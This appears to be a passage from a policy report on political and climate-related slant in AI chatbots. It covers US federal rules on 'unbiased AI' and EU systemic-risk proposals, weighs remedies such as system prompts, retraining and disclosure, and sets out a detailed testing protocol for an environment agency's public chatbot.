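xAI's Grok 4 did well on Anthropic's measure, but a good score doesn't guarantee balanced answers, since Grok 4.3 usually argued only one side in the *Post*'s later test.

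### The US order on neutral AI

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gives federal agencies guidance on applying it. Vought heads the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending.

The order sets two principles for language models that agencies buy. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't favour "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts for those judgements or can readily see them.

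Truth-seeking favours a model that agrees with the German statements on the threat from climate change, while neutrality counts against a model that takes a side on the statements about growth. The guidance doesn't explain how to tell a scientific finding from a dogma when a buyer disputes the finding, and it sets no pass mark. The word "intentionally" also leaves a gap, because much of the lean probably comes from training text and tuning that developers didn't mean to be partisan.

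Agencies mainly collect documents from vendors. They must request an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, resources for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. They can also request system prompts and the results of bias tests. As an example, Vought describes testing a model with pairs of prompts on political topics, the kind of test Anthropic had published four weeks earlier. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

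The rules apply to new purchases from December 11, 2025, and to existing contracts where practicable. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their own procedures. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages the agencies that run them to follow the principles. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. The first objection is serious because the same companies' models get quite different scores on different tests, so a vendor can choose a test it passes.

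Agencies have since begun to write the principles into their own rules. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) circulated a letter that treats both principles as conditions agencies must enforce when they buy language models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, drafted a standard clause. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that the March version required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure compliance with the principles, while the June version required them to ensure it.

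A contractor that resells another company's model can hardly promise that every answer will be neutral. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the General Services Administration's draft AI contract clause, including its terms on unbiased AI. GSA then issued a final clause that incorporated some of the comments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley. Contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours. Formal rulemaking is still to come, so the wording may change again.

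### Climate change in the federal risk framework

The White House published its AI Action Plan on the day of the order. In it, the White House instructs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), according to the framework's online edition. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for super intelligence.

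The framework is a voluntary guide to identifying and managing risks. Deleting climate change from it could make organisations less likely to check their chatbots' answers about the climate, but it would not be an instruction to train models to answer differently.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

Kunkel and colleagues recommend that EU digital laws cover the environmental risks of AI, for instance by treating them as systemic risks. They name the AI Act, which regulates AI systems and models, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines. They also call for better accounting of the emissions AI causes, so their proposal covers more than how models answer survey questions. They name no regulator that has adopted it.

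The present skew would be hard to treat as a systemic risk. Both laws concern serious, large-scale harm, such as damage to health, fundamental rights or elections. Most of the models are skewed by less than one standard deviation, and there is little evidence that default answers change what people do.

Kunkel and colleagues make a better argument when they remark that developers can change a model's attitudes intentionally and continuously. A company that shifted a very popular chatbot's answers in either direction would reach all its users at once. Regulators could require large developers to report such changes without ruling on which answer is right.

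A European rule could also affect US government purchases. Vought's guidance lets US agencies ask vendors which modifications they made to comply with another government's regulations, so a developer that changed its model's answers about climate to comply with an EU rule might have to explain the change to those agencies.

### What the remedies cost and what they fix

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to be neutral. Anthropic put its list of ideal behaviours into the system prompt of its Claude app. It found that system prompts can make "a substantial difference", but it gives no figure and warns that the method isn't foolproof. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall described earlier, readers perceived less slant when the researchers had told the models to be neutral.

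The instruction isn't included when organisations build on Claude through its programming interface. These organisations don't have to follow Anthropic's standards and can configure Claude to reflect their own values. An agency that builds on Claude this way has to write and test its own instruction, and a crude one, such as "always give both sides", may produce false balance on settled science.

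Retraining has a broader effect, but only the developer or someone with access to the weights can do it, and it takes data, computing power and new safety tests. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded Claude during training for answers that fit certain character traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. This trait needs care on climate, because an accurate statement about the cause of warming can sound liberal in the United States. Another trait is safer because it limits the restraint to complex issues on which reasonable people can disagree.

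The effect of such training is hard to isolate. OpenAI's 30 percent improvement is a comparison between successive generations of models, which differ in far more than their political training. The variation among the German Sauerkraut models is better evidence that later training can change models' answers to environmental questions, but their developers weren't trying to remove a skew.

People also disagree about what retraining should achieve. Kunkel and colleagues want training data with more varied environmental knowledge, including Indigenous perspectives, and human raters who can judge sustainability questions critically. This might correct the omissions that van der Ven found and leave the models as green as before, or greener.

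A model can also present several positions and let the user choose. This suits questions such as whether to tax meat, and the main drawback for users is a longer answer. It works poorly for factual questions and annoys people who want a decision. The model still selects which positions to present. A reply that compares a carbon tax with subsidies for clean technology looks balanced, but it leaves out people who want no climate policy and people who want an end to economic growth. A balanced chatbot can also influence people, as the neutral model did in the experiment on political conversations.

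Letting users customise the chatbot is a variant of this. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings for tone and instructions that tailor how ChatGPT communicates facts without changing them. The priorities in its answers may still change, as Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found with custom instructions.

Developers can disclose a model's skew by publishing its system prompt, test results and known leanings. This costs little and lets buyers compare products, but it does not change the model's answers. It is much less useful to people reading those answers, since warnings failed to protect people in the autocomplete experiments. Disclosure therefore works best when it is aimed at those who choose or configure a model, and when the test results cover the version they are about to buy.

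A public body could sensibly instruct the model to be neutral only on questions of value, have it present several positions on those questions, and publish test results. Retraining costs more and is worthwhile only if these measures fail a test on the body's own questions.

### A test for an environment agency

An environment agency planning a public chatbot should test the finished product, with its instructions, documents and search tools, because these can change the answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project likewise criticises audits that query a bare model, because they miss the system people actually use.

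The staff collect 60 questions from the agency's emails, telephone enquiries and website searches, keeping the public's wording and including angry questions. Before seeing any answers, they decide what would count as a good answer to each question.

| Question | Kind | Standard | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an electric car cleaner than a diesel if you count the battery? | Fact | Experts on vehicle emissions | Ignores how the electricity is produced |
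| Will my region run short of drinking water? | Fact | Regional water experts | States a possible shortage as certain |
| Should the government ban short flights? | Value | Main positions, fairly described | Recommends a ban |
| Why should I pay more for heating because of the climate? | Mixed | Experts on the costs, several positions on fairness | Corrects the user and ignores the cost |
| How can I cut my emissions without spending much? | Advice | The user's stated aim and budget | Recommends an expensive heat pump |

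The agency exists to protect the environment and may already advise people to fly less. The chatbot can report that advice, but it should attribute it to the agency and not present it as a scientific finding. On disputed legislation, the chatbot should explain the law and the main arguments.

Next, the staff ask each of the 60 questions while posing as four different users: someone who reveals nothing, someone worried about the climate, someone tired of environmental rules, and a farmer. They ask each version five times in each of three languages, which gives 60 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 3,600 answers. Native speakers check the translations, because a loaded word in one of them could be mistaken for an effect of the language.

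Repeating a question for the same user shows how much the answers vary by chance. Suppose graders score slant from −3 to 3, and two answers to the same user differ by 0.4 points on average, while answers to a worried user and an annoyed one differ by 0.6. Only 0.2 points can then be attributed to the difference between users. The Algorithms+Elections Project subtracted chance variation in this way to measure the effect of ChatGPT's memory. Changes in tone or examples between users may be welcome, but the facts should stay the same.

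For the comparison with experts, at least three specialists answer each factual question without seeing the chatbot's reply. Where they disagree, the chatbot should report the disagreement. For the comparison with the public, the agency can give its chatbot the 17 statements from the German survey. Kunkel and colleagues have published their code and data, with the questions in German and English. An agency in another country would need its own survey. Staff can use a gap on the growth statement to decide which policy answers to read closely, though the gap isn't a failure in itself.

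AI graders can sort the 3,600 answers, but people should judge a sample. If 300 people from across the political spectrum each read ten of 60 selected answers, each answer gets 50 readings. At two minutes per reading, this takes 100 hours in total. The readers mark errors, missing arguments and any slant. If supporters of opposing parties see the same slant, the staff rewrite the instruction and test again. If only one side complains, the staff check the facts first, because an accurate answer may also displease people.

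The test should also include a few longer conversations in which the user grows more sceptical or more alarmed over five turns. Anthropic's test had only single replies, and Cheon found that models that were steady in one exchange became less steady over several.

The agency should publish the questions and results, but hold back another 20 questions so that neither its staff nor the developer can tune the chatbot to the test. It should repeat the whole set whenever the developer updates the model or the staff change the instructions. If the contract allows, the old version should stay in service until the new one has passed.
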